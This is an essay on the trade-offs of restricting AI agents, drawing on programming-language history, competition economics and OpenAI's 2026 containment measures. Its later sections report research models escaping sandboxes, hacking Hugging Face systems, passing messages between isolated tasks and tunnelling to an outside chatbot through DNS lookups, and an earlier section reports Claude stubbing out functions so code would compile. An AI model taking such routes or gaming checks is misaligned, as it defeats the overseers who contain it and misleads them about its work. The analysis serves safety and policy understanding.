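The largest loss from restricting an AI system is probably the tasks it can no longer attempt, and researchers have measured this loss least. To compare two systems fairly, benchmarks normally use only tasks that both can attempt, so they leave this loss out. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks for an agent, and an unrestricted agent completes 92% of them. A restricted agent can attempt only 600, but completes 90% of those. A benchmark of those 600 tasks would show a loss of two percentage points, but the company would get 540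 completed tasks instead of 920. Of the 380 lost, 368 are from tasks the restricted agent can't attempt, and 12 are from its lower success rate on the rest.

Tether's 4.7% has this limitation because it leaves out the runs that Tether couldn't fully follow. People also keep finding new uses for general agents, which no benchmark can include in advance. But a company can sometimes recover part of the loss by dividing the work differently, such as by having an agent draft a contract and a lawyer send it.

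*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that some loss is unavoidable. According to the paper, shields, proof-carrying code, planning over a limited horizon and isolating an AI each give up generality, fast verification or an exact guarantee. A developer can't tell from this how much generality a particular restriction removes, or whether customers would miss it.

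### How stricter programming languages spread

Programmers have faced similar choices before. In C, a programmer has to free each piece of memory by hand once the program no longer needs it. If the program then uses that memory again, it may crash or let an attacker take control. Memory-safe languages rule out such errors. Java, released in 1995, does so with a garbage collector, which frees unused memory while the program runs. The collector takes time and memory, so operating system developers mostly stayed with C.

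Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, checks most uses of memory before the program runs. Its compiler rejects this program:

```
let names = vec!["Ada", "Alan"];
drop(names);
println!("{}", names[0]);
```

The second line releases the list and the third tries to read from it. Rust largely avoids the runtime overhead of a garbage collector, but programmers have to put more effort into writing code that the compiler accepts. The compiler also rejects some harmless programs. Programmers can avoid this by marking code `unsafe`, which lets it use memory addresses that the compiler doesn't check.

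Large projects have mostly adopted Rust gradually. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) lists Linux, Windows, Android and Git among the projects that keep their C code and add Rust beside it. This can work well because new code tends to have more undiscovered bugs than code that people have used and repaired for years. Google reported in November 2025 that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019, after its engineers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. The engineers also withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them.

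Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has replaced its basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files with Rust versions. According to Botmonster Tech, the new tools have had 44 security advisories, none of them for memory bugs. Rust's compiler prevented memory bugs as intended, but it has no specification for what a copying command should do, so it can't check whether the command works correctly. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, is open to Rust but points out that it won't fix errors in a program's logic.

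Programmers accepted the eBPF verifier's restrictions because programs that passed could run in the Linux kernel without the risk of crashing it. Otherwise, a programmer who wanted the kernel to count certain network packets could try to persuade its maintainers to add the feature, or load an unrestricted module that might crash the machine. Kernel developers also relaxed restrictions, such as the one on loops, as the verifier improved.

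Aviation authorities won't certify an airliner without evidence that its software meets its requirements, and manufacturers usually provide this by following an industry standard, DO-178C. A 2011 supplement explains how they can use formal proofs in place of some tests. Airbus had already used a program called Astrée in 2003 to prove that the A340's main flight-control software, about 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors such as division by zero. This was possible partly because the code followed strict rules, with no functions that call themselves and no requests for extra memory while running.

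Aviation rules require evidence but don't generally require proofs, so manufacturers use proofs mainly where they reduce testing or find errors that tests miss. A law that requires a particular restriction can fail. From 1991, US law required the Department of Defense to use Ada, a programming language with strict types, wherever this was cost-effective. Many projects obtained waivers, and the department dropped its requirement in 1997.

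Rust's `unsafe` keyword lets developers bypass some compiler rules in marked sections of code, so most of a program can stay under those rules and reviewers can search for the exceptions. Ada's waivers instead exempted whole projects from the requirement to use the language. A policy for AI agents could follow Rust's example by granting an exception for one tool in one task and recording who approved it, instead of giving the agent unrestricted access whenever a rule gets in the way.

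### Rewriting software with AI

Gradual adoption made sense partly because rewriting a large program used to be risky. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite that a team expects to take nine months can take two years or more, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version and the team has to rebuild those too.

In 2026, AI made such projects much faster. Jarred Sumner's Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Users kept running into crashes and memory leaks. Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the team could have adopted a strict style guide, but people would have had to enforce it, whereas Rust's compiler enforces its rules automatically. He estimated that the rewrite would take a small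 team a year, but it took 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner first had Claude write a guide for translating Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated 1,448 files, with two other copies reviewing each translation. Compiling the result produced about 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among the copies to fix. Finally, the copies fixed the program until it passed Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. The tests didn't have to change, because they were written in TypeScript and depend only on Bun's behavior.

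The compiler alone would not have been enough. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled because they did nothing. In another error, the Rust code called a C library to close a connection, then released the connection's memory before the library had finished using it. Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with an address, so the code compiled. A reviewing copy of Claude found the mistake. The new version still contains a lot of `unsafe` code, which Sumner plans to reduce.

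The coding agent Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs of it in his own copy. Sumner writes that Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change, but he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he had an interest in the project's success.

GitHub migrated a larger project one piece at a time. It moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in 128 separate changes over about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents. He had expected it to take a whole team a year or two. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase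 Rewrite is Back*, puts the cost at about $120,000 for the AI plus three weeks of Toub's own time. The AI therefore cost about 15 cents per line, though colleagues also worked on the project. GitHub published 135 releases during the migration.

GitHub mainly wanted the software to start faster, use less memory and run inside other programs. Safety mattered less because TypeScript already prevents most memory errors. The project still shows that developers may accept a stricter language if it gives them something else they want.

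These projects reduce the engineering work a restriction requires, as do the proofs that AI systems now write. Smaller efforts also take little work now. Lorica reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude to apply formal verification tools to a library for building agents and had 16 proposed bug fixes after a few prompts. Lorica advises most teams to start with bugs like these instead of trying to verify whole applications.

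However, AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing programs. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program acts as a specification, although agents may miss behaviour that nobody documented or tested. No existing program behaves as an aligned AI should, so developers can't get a specification for aligned AI this way. Cheaper engineering also doesn't restore tasks that a restriction rules out. An agent that may not contact strangers can't negotiate with a new supplier, however quickly its policy was written.

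### Why developers may refuse

Customers value general agents because they can deal with situations that nobody planned for. For example, a restricted agent that handles refunds for a shop might be able to look up an order and return up to $100. An unrestricted one could also examine a photograph of the damage, search the courier's website and write to the manufacturer. Each of these abilities gives the agent another way to cause harm but also makes it more useful. That usefulness is the main reason to take seriously Nayebi's doubt that people will restrict the class of agents they build.

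Competition makes it harder for a developer to accept the loss alone. Imagine two developers, A and B, who share a market worth 20. They split it equally if they make the same choice, but a developer who skips the restriction while the other adopts it gets 14 of the 20. Each unrestricted system also costs both developers 3, because accidents make customers and governments distrust the whole industry. Their profits are then:

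| | B restricts | B doesn't restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| A doesn't restrict | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Developer A earns 1 more by skipping the restriction, whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and earn 4, although they would earn 10 if both restricted. With a fine of 2 for unrestricted systems, each developer would instead earn 1 more by restricting. But a fine works only if authorities can detect violations and apply it to every competitor, including those abroad.

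The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would not do so lightly and would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even so, such a clause lets the least careful developer influence what the others require of themselves.

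Developers can also adopt a restriction and then gradually weaken it. If a checker keeps interrupting an agent, the user may give the agent permission to run any command, and the checker then guarantees almost nothing. This can happen without pressure from competitors, because the user notices each interruption but seldom sees the harm that the checker prevented.

### Where developers have accepted restrictions

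Some restrictions have drawbacks small enough that developers may adopt them anyway. TACIT, for example, slightly raised success rates in customer-service tests. Better models should reduce the performance losses from poorly written typed code, but they can't do much about losses from hiding data the agent needs.

Developers can also start with uses in which a mistake is expensive. Suppose a checker for payments blocks 5% of harmless payments, and approving each blocked one takes $1 worth of an employee's time. The checker costs an average of five cents per payment. If a wrong payment costs $10,000, the checker is worth having if it stops at least one wrong payment in every 200,000 payments. For an agent that suggests restaurants, the same rate of false alarms would annoy users and bring little benefit.

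OpenAI accepted much more burdensome restrictions in 2026, after an accident. In July, during a cybersecurity test, one of its research models got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model reached the internet through an internal service for software packages. It also wrote files to that service, which let supposedly isolated agents leave messages for one another.

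In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that safety monitoring during development requires about 20% more computing. In September, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

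Under the new rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞 reports that each job runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and a further barrier cuts the whole group of machines off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if that system fails.

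OpenAI also wants developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as a goal the company is working towards, but says such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

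OpenAI restricts its models with containment that has not been proved secure. The company tested the barriers by having its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Fixing these weaknesses strengthens the containment, but the models may have missed others.

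An agent had already used one such route on 20 September, while working on a training task that involved searching for information. It sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Looking up `is-7-prime.example.com`, for example, may deliver those words to whoever runs example.com, and the reply can contain an answer. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent layers. The job now stops automatically if OpenAI's monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

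Trying to prove that no data could leave might have revealed this DNS route in advance. The solver that compares OpenShell's policies could also search a formal description of a network for any path from the training machines to the outside. It would find the DNS route only if the description included name lookups, and it would not cover faults in the virtual machines. But the specification is short, and OpenAI controls every machine involved.

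OpenAI lifts the isolation once its own staff start using a model for their work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment tests, automatic filters and monitoring. Engineers can build an offline imitation of the internet for training, but an agent cut off from the company's code can't help write that code.
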